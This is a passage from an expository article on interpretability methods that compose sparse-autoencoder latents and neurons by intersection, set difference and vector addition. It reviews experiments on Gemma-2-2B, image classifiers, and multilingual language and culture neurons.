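No single half-space can select the surrounded cluster, and it behaves accordingly. The results for artificial clusters come from the best of ten training runs, because the theorems concern the best that latents can do. F1 varied considerably between runs, even for one latent, but the general pattern stayed the same.

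The number of latents a concept needs can depend on the SAE as much as on the concept, as the outer cluster and the tench show. One line is enough to separate the outer cluster, and in some SAEs a single latent had an F1 of 1. A linear classifier trained on the labels could separate the tench photographs from the others with an error of about one in 100,000 on its training data, so one half-space is almost enough for the tench. But this SAE had no latent with the right boundary, so a group of latents was needed.

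The number of latents needed can also depend on how the analyst chooses them. Ranking latents by their individual F1 doesn't account for whether they remove different errors. Relaxed Decision Regions have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues tried every possible group of latents in small SAEs trained on the artificial clusters, and found groups that had only slightly higher F1 scores but needed fewer latents. The surrounded cluster may therefore need fewer than the seven latents in the table.

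A further experiment left the tench photographs out of SAE training. With these photographs included, a single Top-K latent could reach an F1 of 0.98, and the best ReLU result was 0.87. Without them, the best results were 0.80 for Top-K and 0.74 for ReLU. The ReLU group had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.61, so it rarely selected other classes but missed more than a third of the tench photographs. Latents learned from other classes can therefore combine to select much of a new class, although the tench is a favourable case because it is the easiest of the ten classes to separate.

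### Why extra latents lose true cases

Adding a latent to an all-of group can only remove inputs, so it never raises recall, and it lowers recall if the latent misses any example the group still covers. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with five examples, t1 to t5, and three latents. Latent a is active on all five examples, b misses t5, and c misses t1. Each latent covers at least 80% of the concept, but all three are active only on t2, t3 and t4, or 60%. If ten latents each missed an independently chosen random tenth of a concept's examples, the group would cover only about 35% of them.

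In the experiments on Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and colleagues intersected all the latents that were active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with a given letter. The intersection contained less than 70% of the letter's tokens in 99% of cases for ReLU SAEs and 84% for Top-K SAEs. When they used only the smallest of these latents, this happened in about 3% to 4% of cases.

How soon the loss in recall outweighs the gain in precision depends on how many latents are active on a typical input. In very sparse SAEs, each latent tends to cover a different part of a concept, so F1 usually fell as soon as a second latent joined the group. At intermediate sparsity, the first few latents removed mostly false positives, so F1 rose before it fell. In dense SAEs, the latents were active on many of the same inputs, so F1 rose slowly and the best groups were larger. The rank correlation between the best group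 size and the average number of active latents was between 0.76 and 0.82.

### Why one Top-K latent can do the work of several

Of the 15 photograph and review concepts, 13 had their best ReLU score with a group of latents. But when Zhang and colleagues compared both types of SAE, 12 of the 15 had their best overall score with a single Top-K latent. A large improvement from combining latents can simply mean that the single latents were poor.

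Only the K latents with the highest scores are active under Top-K, so the activating set of each latent depends on the scores of all the others as well as its own. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) describes this set as a union of regions, one for each group of K latents that includes the latent. Each region contains the inputs on which that group has the K highest scores. It is bounded by K(N − K) comparisons, one between each latent in the group and each latent outside it, where N is the total number of latents.

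This union need not be convex. Zhang and colleagues give an example on a line with three latents and K = 2, whose scores at position x are

z₁ = 1, z₂ = x + 2, z₃ = 2 − x.

At x = −2 the scores are 1, 0 and 4, and at x = 2 they are 1, 4 and 0, so the first latent is active at both points. At x = 0 the other two scores are both 2, so the first latent is inactive, even though its own score is still 1. Its activating set has a gap between −1 and 1. No group of ReLU latents could produce a set with such a gap under the all-of reading.

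Competition can remove false positives in this way, but it can also remove true cases, as in feature absorption. It helps only when it removes more false positives than true cases. A single Top-K latent may also be less simple than it seems, because other latents help determine which inputs activate it. If we retrained the SAE with different competing latents, the same score could produce a different activating set.

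Neither architecture recovered all the information in the original activations. On the Imagenette classes, the best SAE F1 scores were 0.897 for Top-K and 0.752 for ReLU, while a linear classifier reached about 0.998. The comparison favours the classifier, because it was trained with the labels and scored on its training data, but the gap is large.

### Do intersections of latents have a meaning?

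A high F1 shows that a group matches a concept somebody had already labelled. Zhang and colleagues also started from pairs of latents in Gemma-2-2B and asked whether their intersections had any describable meaning. They selected 120 pairs in which the latents were active together at least five times as often as chance would predict, in both the training and the test tokens. They then tested each intersection as follows:

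1. Show a language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, 30 training tokens from the intersection and 30 from outside it. The outside tokens are similar in length and frequency, and in whether they are English words, so these properties cannot give the answer away.
2. Ask the model for a rule of at most 20 words, or for "no clear pattern" if it sees none.
3. In a separate query, give the model only the rule and a set of new tokens, and ask which tokens satisfy the rule.
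4. Compare its selection with the tokens that really belong to the intersection, and compute F1.

The rule had an F1 above 0.7 for 37 of the 120 intersections, or 31%. With 120 pairs, the true share could plausibly be from 23% to 40%, and this estimate applies only to latents that are often active together. Rules for the difference between two latents did much worse.

In one successful pair, the first latent responds to names of ancient peoples, rulers and places, such as "Hadrian" and "Pompeii", and the second responds to words for outdated or old things, such as "archaic" and "vintage". Their intersection contains words about ancient times, such as "fossil" and "antiquity".

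Another intersection expresses a concept that seems new compared with the descriptions of its two latents. One latent responds to forms of "add" and their translations, and the other to verbs for arranging and sorting. Their intersection contains verbs for adding, inserting, attaching, removing and deleting, and its rule has an F1 of 0.94. Neither description mentions deletion, but the "add" latent must already respond to verbs for deleting, because every word in the intersection activates both latents. Such descriptions are often incomplete. In a random sample of latents, 79% received a rule, but only 26% passed a similar test on new tokens.

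Six of the 120 intersections had no describable pattern, even with latents that were active together 18 times as often as expected by chance. Frequent co-activation can therefore help find candidates for testing, but it is not itself evidence of a shared meaning.

### How far to trust the 31%

The test in step 3 scores broad rules too highly, because it uses a fixed number of tokens from each group, whereas most tokens in the full vocabulary lie outside any one intersection. In the same experiments, a rule for the latent assigned to the letter "b" scored 0.93 on such a sample but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The rules for the 37 successful intersections were also too broad. When Zhang and colleagues applied them to other tokens, the median intersection contained only 34% of the tokens that satisfied its rule, although 75% of the tokens in the intersection satisfied it.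 The rules seem to describe the right kind of word, but an intersection usually contains only some of those words.

A language model also sorted the 37 intersections by how they relate to their two latents. It labeled 14 as what the two latents obviously share, 16 as only part of what they share, and 7 as new concepts. This classification is weaker evidence than the F1 scores, because the model's answers did not predict whether a rule would work. When asked whether an intersection captured what its latents shared, the model answered yes for 38% of the intersections with a good rule and 37% of the others.

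An analyst usually cannot name an intersection by joining the descriptions of its members with "and". Zhang and colleagues tried this by selecting the tokens that satisfied the rules for both latents. The selection had an F1 above 0.7 for only 7.5% of the pairs, compared with 31% for rules written for the intersections themselves. *PolySAE* (2026) tested an SAE with extra terms for interactions between pairs of latents. Of 70,000 pairs, 8,550 (12%) scored above 0.9 for how well the interaction matched the combined meaning of its two latents. The 12% is not comparable with the 7.5% because the scores and thresholds differ. An intersection with an unexpected meaning would presumably score badly in the PolySAE test.

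### Intersections of human concepts

The test can also start with a conjunction of human concepts rather than with the latents. Zhang and colleagues assigned a latent to each of two concepts, such as "has a leading space" and "starts with a capital", and checked whether the intersection of the two latents matched the tokens with both properties. The table shows how often the F1 was above 0.7 across all 36 SAEs.

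| Human conjunction | Best single latent | Intersection of the two assigned latents | Intersection of larger groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leading space AND capital | 0% | 36% | 33% |
| First letter AND a leading space or capital | 0% | 7.3% | 11.7% |
| Word list AND a leading space or capital | 0.1% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| First letter AND second letter | 0.3% | 0% | 1.3% |

In the first row, two latents together often express a conjunction that no single latent does, which is the main potential benefit of intersection. The other rows show how much this result depends on the latents. For a first letter combined with a space or capital, the intersection's F1 had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the F1 of the worse latent. If the latent for "s" also responds to tokens with "s" as the second letter, requiring a leading space still leaves many of these errors.

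Xiong studied intersections in language models without SAEs. A single direction with a threshold recovered attributes such as "can fly" with an average F1 between 70% and 83%, compared with 45% to 50% for random directions, so half-spaces seem to describe many attributes well. The evidence for combining concepts is harder to interpret because Xiong intersects two concepts by taking the lower of their two scores on each attribute. With yes-or-no attributes, this keeps only the attributes that both concepts have. The result has fewer requirements, so by the order reversal described earlier it is a broader concept.

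The examples show a related problem. The ten highest-ranked terms for the intersection of "horse" and "zebra" are all words for horses, such as "pony" and "mare", and none of these animals is also a zebra. In a larger test on pairs of concepts that share a known narrower concept, the method ranked the correct answer higher than two simpler methods did. That may show that it finds closely related narrower terms, but an intersection must also exclude anything that belongs to only one of the two concepts.

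## Difference: finding what sets one concept apart

Set difference is the natural operation for finding what distinguishes a concept from a similar one. An intersection combines requirements but doesn't show which of them makes the difference. For example, baskets and shopping carts both activate n1 (filled container), so to see how a network could tell them apart, we need to look at the neurons they don't share. As with union, we can apply set difference to neurons or to inputs, to answer different questions.

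### Subtracting neurons and subtracting inputs

In the invented basket data, the basket group is {n1, n3} and the cart group is {n1, n2, n4}. Removing the cart group's neurons from the basket group leaves n3, the carrying-handle neuron. The handle distinguishes baskets from carts, but it doesn't define a basket, because n3 also responds to the bucket.

Under the all-of reading, subtracting neurons can only keep or enlarge the set of selected images:

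g(M) ⊆ g(M \ N).

Subtracting activating sets has the opposite effect. The difference between the activating sets of neurons a and b is

{x : a(x) > δ and b(x) ≤ δ},

which is never larger than the activating set of a. For example, removing the images that activate n3 from those that activate n2 (shop shelves) leaves the four carts and the empty aisle.

| Subtraction | Neurons left | Images selected |
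|---|---|---|
| Basket group minus cart group | n3 | 4 baskets, bucket |
| Cart group minus basket group | n2, n4 | 4 carts |
| Images of n2 minus images of n3 | – | 4 carts, empty aisle |
| Images of n3 minus images of n2 | – | 1 basket, bucket |
| Images of n1 minus images of n4 | – | 4 baskets |

Subtracting inputs sometimes produces a useful concept. The last row selects exactly the baskets, which in this sample are the filled containers without wheels. The row above it selects b4 and the bucket, whose main similarity is that neither photo has shelves in the background. Both subtractions add a "not active" requirement like those in Hirth and Hanika's tables.

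A third operation subtracts directions in activation space, and works with numbers instead of sets.

### What a neuron list leaves out

A neuron can remain after subtraction even though the comparison concept usually activates it. In the table, three of the four baskets activate n2, the neuron for shop shelves, but the strict rule excludes it from the basket group because one basket doesn't. Subtracting the basket group from the cart group therefore leaves n2, so shop shelves appear to distinguish carts from baskets. Under the 70% rule, n2 joins the basket group, and the subtraction leaves only n4, the neuron for wheels.

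The rule for the target concept should therefore be strict, to keep only neurons that reliably respond to it, while the rule for the comparison concept should be lenient, to remove any neuron that often responds to that concept too. If both rules use a cut-off of 70%, a neuron that is active on 71% of baskets and 69% of carts counts as basket-specific, although it responds to both almost equally often.

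Subtracting several comparison concepts at once can remove too much. The carts activate n1 and the bucket activates only n3, so subtracting the neurons of both from the basket group leaves no neurons. Yet the pair {n1, n3} selects exactly the baskets, because neither the carts nor the bucket activate both neurons.

We can avoid this by making each comparison separately. Baskets minus carts leaves n3, and baskets minus the bucket leaves n1. Requiring both neurons then excludes the carts and the bucket.

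### Choosing a close comparison

The examples suggest the following procedure:

1. Choose a comparison concept that resembles the target in most respects.
2. Select a neuron group for each concept in the same layer of the same network, and subtract the comparison group from the target group.
3. Inspect the inputs that most strongly activate the remaining neurons, including inputs that belong to neither concept.
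4. Test the remaining neurons on new inputs that resemble the target but lack the supposed cue, and on others that have the cue but do not belong to the target.

The first step determines how much the subtraction can reveal. The bicycle activates only n4, so subtracting its neurons from the basket group removes nothing. Carts are a better choice because they share n1 with the baskets. The last step could use photos of a basket with its handle folded away and a toolbox with a carrying handle. A neuron that detects handles should respond to the toolbox but not to the basket.

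Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, give a similar reason for using close comparisons when checking a neuron's label. They call two concepts co-hyponyms if both are kinds of the same broader concept, as golden retrievers and Pembroke corgis are both dogs. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.9 on golden retrievers, 0.3 on Pembrokes and 0.1 on cats and horses. If the comparison images show only cats and horses, "Pembroke" seems to be a perfect label, because every Pembroke activates the neuron more strongly than any cat or horse. Adding golden retrievers to the comparison shows that the label is wrong, because they activate the neuron more strongly than Pembrokes do.

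Their method, designed for the models of 2024, automates this test. A language model lists the siblings of a proposed concept and writes captions for the concept and its siblings, which an image generator turns into pictures. The method scores the neuron by AUC, as INVERT does, but compares pictures of the concept with pictures of its siblings. The score is high only if the neuron distinguishes the concept from similar ones. A neuron that responds equally to all dogs would score close to 1 for "golden retriever" against pictures without dogs, but only about 0.5 against other breeds.

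The language model chooses sibling concepts by meaning, but an image network may confuse things that merely look alike, so siblings are not always the most informative comparison. For example, ResNet-18's "clean room" neuron also responded to igloos, which few people would list as a sibling of clean rooms. An analyst can therefore also compare the target with the classes that the network most often confuses with it.

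### Basketball or volleyball?

In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison for a basketball photograph that their network had misclassified as volleyball. They examined which latents had contributed to the score for each class.

FaCT makes this question easier to answer by including an SAE in the classifier. The later layers receive only the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, so the class scores depend entirely on the latents. The network also uses B-cos layers, which have no offsets. For any one image, such a network acts like multiplication by a matrix, although the matrix changes from image to image. The score of class c is therefore an exact sum over the latents k:

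score(c) = Σ_k contribution(k, c).

The SAE used for the basketball photograph had 16,384 latents, of which at most 16 could be active at each position in the image. Across the networks and layers that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested, adding an SAE reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by less than 3%.

For the misclassified photograph, they selected six latents from the twelve that contributed most to each score:

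| Latent | What it responds to | Contributes to |
|---|---|---|
| A | balls | both scores |
| B | jerseys | both scores |
| C | people in sports shirts | both scores |
| D | limbs | both scores |
| E | labelled "volleyball" | volleyball |
| F | labelled "basketball" | basketball |

If we treat the contributing latents as sets, volleyball minus basketball leaves E, and basketball minus volleyball leaves F. The four shared latents explain why the classes are easy to confuse, since both sports involve a ball and people in jerseys. A program labeled E and F by matching latents to common English words. Its labels name the classes but not the visible cue that distinguishes them, so an analyst would still need to inspect the images that activate E and F.

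The groups also omit the size of each contribution. Suppose the ball latent adds 5 to the volleyball score and 3 to the basketball score, while E adds 1 to volleyball and F adds 2 to basketball. Volleyball wins by 6 to 5, although the latents that contribute to only one class favour basketball. The ball latent decides the result, but set difference removes it because it contributes to both scores. FaCT allows a more informative calculation, because the gap between two class scores is the sum of the gaps in the contributions:

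score(volleyball) − score(basketball) = Σ_k [contribution(k, volleyball) − contribution(k, basketball)].

Even these exact contributions don't directly predict what would happen if someone switched off E. The matrix depends on the activations, so removing one latent can change the contributions of the others.

### Why the concepts need a shared basis

Subtraction requires both groups to come from the same collection of neurons or latents. CRAFT, an earlier method, finds a separate set of concepts for each class. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used it to study the same confusion in a different network, ResNet-50. It produced one concept for basketball and another for volleyball that both seemed to represent the floor, but it didn't link the two.

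If the two floor concepts count as different elements, subtracting the volleyball concepts from the basketball concepts leaves "floor" as a supposed difference between the sports. Removing the duplicate by hand would replace the set operation with a person's judgment about which images look alike. In FaCT, a latent has the same identity whichever class it contributes to, so we can compare the groups directly.

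Latents that classes share can still matter to the network. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found a few latents in early layers that were active on every image, and deleting them sharply reduced accuracy across classes. Subtracting one class's latents from another's would remove these first. That is reasonable when looking for a cue that distinguishes the classes, but a mistake when asking what the network needs to recognise either one.

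### Leftover inputs rarely have a clear meaning

Subtracting the activating sets of latents has worked poorly. Zhang and colleagues applied their rule-writing test to both differences (A minus B and B minus A) for the same 120 pairs of Gemma-2-2B latents. The rule had an F1 above 0.7 for 1% to 4% of the differences, compared with 31% for the intersections.

The examples below come from the intersections with the best rules. The number in brackets is the rule's balanced accuracy, which averages the share of tokens inside the set that the rule accepts and the share of tokens outside the set that it rejects. Random guessing gives 0.5.

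| Both latents active | Only the first active | Only the second active |
|---|---|---|
| verbs for adding, inserting, attaching or deleting (0.97) | forms and translations of "add" (0.44) | English verbs for arranging, sorting or assigning (0.50) |
| female first names (0.94) | female names, especially spellings of "Sarah" (0.38) | mostly female, Romance-style names (0.38) |
| words about ancient times (0.94) | names of ancient peoples, rulers and places (0.69) | words for outdated or old things (0.62) |
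| words for popular or famous (0.94) | words like "common" and "usual" (0.50) | words of praise, such as "legendary" (0.41) |

Across all the differences, the rules had an average balanced accuracy of 0.50, no better than guessing, even though they sound plausible. They accepted only 27% of the tokens they were supposed to describe, and 34% to 41% of the tokens that activated both latents.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that, for most pairs of latents, the intersection contains the most typical tokens of both, and each difference contains the less typical tokens that remain. A rule for "female names" describes the first latent's typical tokens, but many of those also activate the second latent, so they lie outside the difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that analysts should not interpret such differences as features.

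Inactivity is also weaker evidence than activity. A latent can be inactive because its concept is absent, but also because its activation fell just below the threshold, other latents ranked higher in a Top-K SAE, or feature absorption caused a more specific latent to fire instead. For example, if we remove the tokens that activate a "starts with S" latent from another latent's activating set, "short" can remain even though it starts with S. The difference can therefore include both tokens that lack the second concept and tokens that have it but didn't activate its latent.

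The choice of pairs may have made the differences look worse than they usually are. The latents in each pair were often active together, so the typical tokens were likely to end up in the intersection. Two latents that overlap less might have more meaningful differences. In the basket data, n1 minus n4 selects exactly the baskets, and the experiment doesn't rule out similar cases among real latents.

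This result counts against subtracting activating sets, but it does not test subtracting neuron groups. For two single latents A and B, the group difference {A} \ {B} is {A}, so removing B changes nothing. Subtracting groups is informative only when they contain several neurons and share some of them. Subtracting groups also never requires the removed neurons to be inactive. In the basket example, n3 remains a cue for baskets even when n1 is active on the same image.

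### Language-specific and shared neurons

Multilingual language models offer a better test because researchers can select a group of neurons for each language, separate the shared neurons from the rest, and switch off each set. In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this for 20 models and six languages: English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German.

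They use "neuron" for a row or column of one of the model's weight matrices. A neuron belongs to a language's group N_ℓ if setting it to zero changes the model's output by more than a threshold on the sentences in that language. The shared and "exclusive" neurons are then

N_shared = ∩_ℓ N_ℓ and N_exclusive,ℓ = N_ℓ \ N_shared.

Each kind made up roughly 0.3% of a model's neurons. The name "exclusive" is misleading because a neuron that five of the six languages share still counts as exclusive for each of the five. Suppose the French group is {a, b, c}, the German group is {a, b, d} and the Swahili group is {a, e}. The shared set is {a}, so French keeps b and c as exclusive neurons, although German also uses b. Subtracting the union of the other groups from the French group would leave c, the only neuron unique to French. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, adding another language can only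 shrink the shared set and move neurons into the exclusive sets.

They switched off neurons and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as a model predicts text less accurately. Switching off either the shared or the exclusive neurons raised perplexity substantially, while switching off random groups of the same size barely changed it. This difference is partly due to the selection method, because they had chosen neurons whose removal changed the output and used text from the same collection for selection and testing.

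The comparison between shared and exclusive neurons is more informative, because both kinds passed the same selection test. Chen and colleagues divide the increase in perplexity by the number of neurons switched off:

importance = (ΔPPL_shared / |N_shared|) / (ΔPPL_exclusive / |N_exclusive|).

In older models such as LLaMA-1-7B and the Qwen1.5 series, switching off shared neurons had similar effects to switching off exclusive ones. In the newer Qwen2.5 series, switching off shared neurons often raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude more than switching off exclusive ones. Among models of similar size in the same series, the ratio of shared to exclusive neurons correlated with performance on multilingual tests (0.92 on average).

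The size of the gap depends partly on the measure. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so it grows very quickly once a model breaks down. If the loss starts at 2, raising it to 5 increases perplexity by about 141, while raising it to 11 increases perplexity by about 59,900. The second increase in loss is three times the first, but it raises perplexity by about 425 times as much. The shared neurons in the newer models probably matter more, but not by as much as the perplexity ratio suggests.

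Chen and colleagues take the importance of the shared neurons as a sign of abstract thought that does not depend on any language, but the ablations show only that the model needs these neurons. A neuron that the model needs for any text, for instance to keep its activations in a normal range, would also appear in all six groups, and switching it off would also cause great damage. Showing that the shared neurons carry meaning or reasoning would require testing what the model can still do without them.

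Chen and colleagues also tried training only selected neurons on general text, then measured accuracy on school mathematics problems in five languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the exclusive neurons raised average accuracy by 4.0 percentage points, while training an equal number of random neurons lowered it by 0.6. In the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, training the shared neurons raised it by 5.7 points and training the exclusive neurons by 3.6. Training the neurons left by subtraction can therefore improve results in mathematics, but this doesn't show that each of them serves a particular language.

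*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) similarly separates individual model parameters that were important for all three languages studied from those that were especially important for one. Zeroing the parameters specific to one language impaired the model more selectively than zeroing the shared ones, as one would expect if the subtraction had separated the two roles.

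### Subtracting language from culture

A language and its culture are harder to separate than two languages, because most texts about a culture are written in its language. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried to separate them by subtracting language neurons from culture neurons. They studied six language-culture pairs, including Danish, Persian and Chinese.

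They selected language neurons with an existing method called LAPE. Let p_k be the share of tokens in language k on which a neuron's activation is above zero. The method divides each p_k by their sum to obtain p′_k, and calculates the entropy

LAPE = −Σ_k p′_k log p′_k.

A neuron that is equally active in all six languages has the highest possible entropy, about 1.79 with natural logarithms. One that is active on 40% of Danish tokens and 2% of tokens in each of the other languages has an entropy of about 0.82. Namazifard and Galke kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, provided they were active often enough in at least one language. They calculated entropy on Wikipedia articles to find language neurons, and on a collection of proverbs, social norms, survey answers, literature and other material from each culture to find culture neurons.

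Let C be the neurons for a culture and L those for its language. The difference C \ L contains the "pure culture neurons", and the intersection C ∩ L contains the neurons in both groups. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons were pure. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off only the pure culture neurons raised perplexity about 76.3% as much as switching off all the culture neurons. The effect was mostly limited to text from the matching culture, and switching off random groups of equal size had almost no effect.

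Unlike the latent differences in Gemma-2-2B, the remaining neurons have a measurable, specific effect. The ablation shows that they matter for a particular collection of text, but not that they represent culture independently of language. Each culture is paired with one language, so a neuron for informal Danish could also pass the test. It might be active on Danish proverbs and conversations, rarely active on Danish Wikipedia, and inactive on Persian text.

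A closer comparison would follow the earlier advice about near neighbours and change either the culture or the language while keeping the other fixed. If a neuron represents Danish culture, it should respond more strongly to an English description of Danish customs than to an English description of Persian customs. If it represents informal Danish, it should respond to a casual conversation in Danish about any country.

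Namazifard and Galke also found no pure culture neuron that all six cultures shared, and took this as evidence that the model represents cultures very specifically. But their selection method makes this result likely, because it kept only the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, and a neuron that responded about equally to all six cultures would have high entropy.

The remaining neurons also depend on how one finds the group to subtract. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares LAPE with a second method, SLN, by dividing their selections into three parts and switching off each part in Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B:

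| Neurons switched off | Effect on the intended language | Effect on other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by both methods | clear | close to zero |
| Selected only by SLN | larger than for LAPE alone in nearly all languages | – |
| Selected only by LAPE | weakest of the three | more widespread |

The neurons selected only by LAPE were the largest of the three groups but had the weakest effect on the intended language. The intersection is a useful check here because two methods are less likely to make the same mistake. However, the SLN-only neurons show that the intersection also leaves out neurons that affect a language.

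This matters for the subtraction of language from culture, which relied on LAPE alone. LAPE may have missed some neurons that affect a language, and any of these that were also culture neurons would have remained in the "pure" group. Subtracting the union of both methods' selections would be a stricter test. If the remaining neurons still affected text from the matching culture, it would be harder to attribute their effect to missed language neurons.

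## Adding and subtracting directions instead of sets

All the set operations begin with a threshold, which discards how strongly a neuron responds. Instead, we can keep the activation values and treat a concept as a direction in activation space. If v is the list of activations for an input and u is a direction of length 1, the strength of the concept is the dot product u · v, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Composing concepts then means adding and subtracting their directions.

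A threshold turns a direction back into a set, since the inputs with u · v > δ form a half-space, like the activating set of a ReLU latent. But operations on vectors follow different rules from operations on sets.

### Why the span of "dog" and "cat" is not their union

Suppose that in an invented model the direction for "dog" is (1, 0) and the direction for "cat" is (0, 1). Their span is the set of all vectors we can reach by scaling the two and adding or subtracting them, which here is the whole plane. Other ways of combining them give smaller regions:

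| Region | Dog (1, 0) | Half of each (0.5, 0.5) | Both in full (1, 1) | Dog minus cat (1, −1) |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Union of the two rays | yes | no | no | no |
| Convex hull | yes | yes | no | no |
| Cone (no negative amounts) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Span | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Only the union leaves out the mixtures. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether a vector such as (0.5, 0.5) comes from a photograph of a dog beside a cat, from a blurred animal that could be either, or from no real input.

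The mixtures also break a rule that sets obey. For sets, (A ∪ B) ∩ C always equals (A ∩ C) ∪ (B ∩ C). Let A be the line through "dog", B the line through "cat" and C the diagonal through (1, 1), and replace union with span. The span of A and B contains C, so its intersection with C is C. But A and B each meet C only at zero, so the span of those two intersections is only zero. An analyst who replaces sets with subspaces therefore cannot freely rearrange ANDs and ORs.

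### Red umbrellas and rain gear

In *Information Processing by Neuron Populations in the Central Nervous System*, Nilsson (2026) develops an algebra in which concepts are cones. The theory concerns brains, and Nilsson does not test it on AI models. In its neuron model, the adjustable connections cannot have negative strength, so a neuron can add the inputs they carry but cannot subtract one from another. The vectors it can produce from v₁, …, v_m are λ₁v₁ + … + λ_m v_m with every λ ≥ 0, and these form a convex cone.

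Four operations on cones a and b correspond roughly to the set operations:

- The sum a + b contains every vector obtained by adding one from a to one from b. Nilsson interprets it as generalisation.
- The intersection a ∩ b contains the vectors that lie in both cones, and stands for AND.
- The projection of a onto b replaces each vector in a with the nearest vector in b, then takes the cone that the results generate. It extracts a property.
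- The rejection of b from a keeps what the projection leaves out, x minus its nearest vector in b, and again takes the cone that the results generate. It acts as a difference.

In Nilsson's example, projecting "red umbrella" onto "colour" extracts "red". Summing "umbrella", "raincoat" and "rubber boots" may produce "rain gear", and removing the "rain gear" component from "red umbrella" leaves "red".

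We can check this with three invented coordinates, for red, blue and rain gear. Let "red umbrella" be the ray through (1, 0, 1), "colour" the cone generated by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and "rain gear" the ray through (0, 0, 1). Projecting (1, 0, 1) onto "colour" gives the nearest colour, (1, 0, 0), which is red. Removing the rain-gear part gives the same result. "Red umbrella" and "colour" intersect only at zero, because a red umbrella isn't a colour, so projection can recover a shared property that intersection misses.

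In that example, the rejection points along red only because red and rain gear are at right angles. Suppose instead that red is (1, 0) and rain gear is (0.6, 0.8), so a red umbrella is (1.6, 0.8). Its projection onto rain gear is (0.96, 1.28), and the rejection is (0.64, −0.48), which points about 37 degrees away from red. Features that share neurons are often not at right angles, so in a real network the rejection may not represent the concept an analyst expected.

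Addition has the same ambiguity as union. Adding the vectors for "red" and "rain gear" gives a narrower concept, but summing the cones for "umbrella" and "raincoat" gives a broader one. The sum of two cones is their join, the smallest cone that contains both. Like the join of two formal concepts, it can include things that belong to neither.

Rejection can test for hierarchy, because cone a lies inside cone b exactly when rejecting b from a leaves only zero. For example, the cone generated by (1, 0) and (1, 1) lies inside the one generated by (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both have the same span, so a method that used only subspaces would treat them as the same. A cone keeps the proportions of a mixture but not its overall strength, because it contains every positive multiple of its vectors.

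Limiting how many directions can be mixed makes a cone more like a union. Nilsson compares the algebra with work by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, who describe part of a language model's activations as non-negative combinations of at most k directions from a large collection. These combinations form a union of many small cones. With k = 1, dog and cat would remain separate rays, while k = 2 would also allow mixtures of the two. Reconstructions in a Top-K SAE have the same form, apart from a fixed offset.

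### A parent vector and the step to its child

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known account of hierarchy in terms of directions. It concerns the last step of a language model, where the model has turned the preceding text into a vector ℓ and gives each possible next token y a probability proportional to exp(ℓ · g(y)). Here g(y) is the token's unembedding vector after whitening, a transformation that makes the token vectors vary equally in every direction.

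Park and colleagues define a concept by the effect of adding its vector to ℓ. Adding the vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. They prove that, if such a vector exists, every animal word has the same positive dot product with it, and with a suitable choice of origin every other word has a dot product of zero. A threshold between the two values would then select exactly the animal words. They expect trained models to come close to this ideal without reaching it.

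A second theorem concerns hierarchy. If p is the vector for a parent concept and c the vector for its child, then

p · (c − p) = 0.

The child's vector is the parent's vector plus a refinement at right angles to it. For example, if "animal" is (3, 0) and "mammal" is (3, 2), the refinement is (0, 2), and its dot product with "animal" is 3 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0. The parent and child are not at right angles to each other, since their dot product is 9 and the angle between them is about 34 degrees.

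Suppose that mammal words also lie at (3, 2). Bird words must then lie at (3, −4.5), which has a dot product of 9 with "animal" and 0 with "mammal". Adding 0.1 times the animal vector to ℓ raises the scores of mammal and bird words by 0.9 each. Both become about 2.5 times as likely relative to non-animal words, and the ratio between their probabilities stays the same. Adding 0.1 times the mammal vector raises the scores of mammal words by 1.3 and does not change the scores of bird words.

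Park and colleagues represent a category with several values, such as {mammal, bird}, by a polytope, the convex hull of the values' vectors. Two values give a line segment, three give a triangle, and four usually give a tetrahedron. The corners represent the values, and the interior again contains mixtures. One mixture in this example has a sensible interpretation, because the segment from (3, 2) to (3, −4.5) passes through (3, 0), which represents an animal of no particular kind.

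### The WordNet test

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B, an earlier model than Gemma-2-2B, and on LLaMA-3-8B. They took 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. For each concept, they used some of its words to fit a vector on which those words had similar projections. They then projected the remaining words onto this vector, scaled so that, under the theory, the projection should be 1 for words in the concept and 0 for others.

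For most noun concepts in Gemma-2B, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When Park and colleagues shuffled the token vectors among the words, the held-out words no longer stood out from random words. The results for LLaMA-3-8B were largely similar. Shuffling kept the sizes and overlaps of the categories the same, so these results are good evidence that single directions can capture many WordNet categories.

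It also doesn't contradict the set-based tests, in which human hierarchies rarely stayed nested among SAE latents. Those tests could use only the latents an SAE had already learned, whereas Park and colleagues fitted a new vector to each category using its labels. Park and colleagues also studied only the model's output layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that their method covers only concepts that fit in a single token, which excludes cases such as "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player". It looks for hierarchies in the intermediate layers rather than the output layer.

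### Does the right angle show a hierarchy?

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the right angles and polytopes would appear even for meaningless categories. It reports that Park and colleagues' code produces similar pictures for emotion words, nonsense categories of unrelated objects, and random token vectors.

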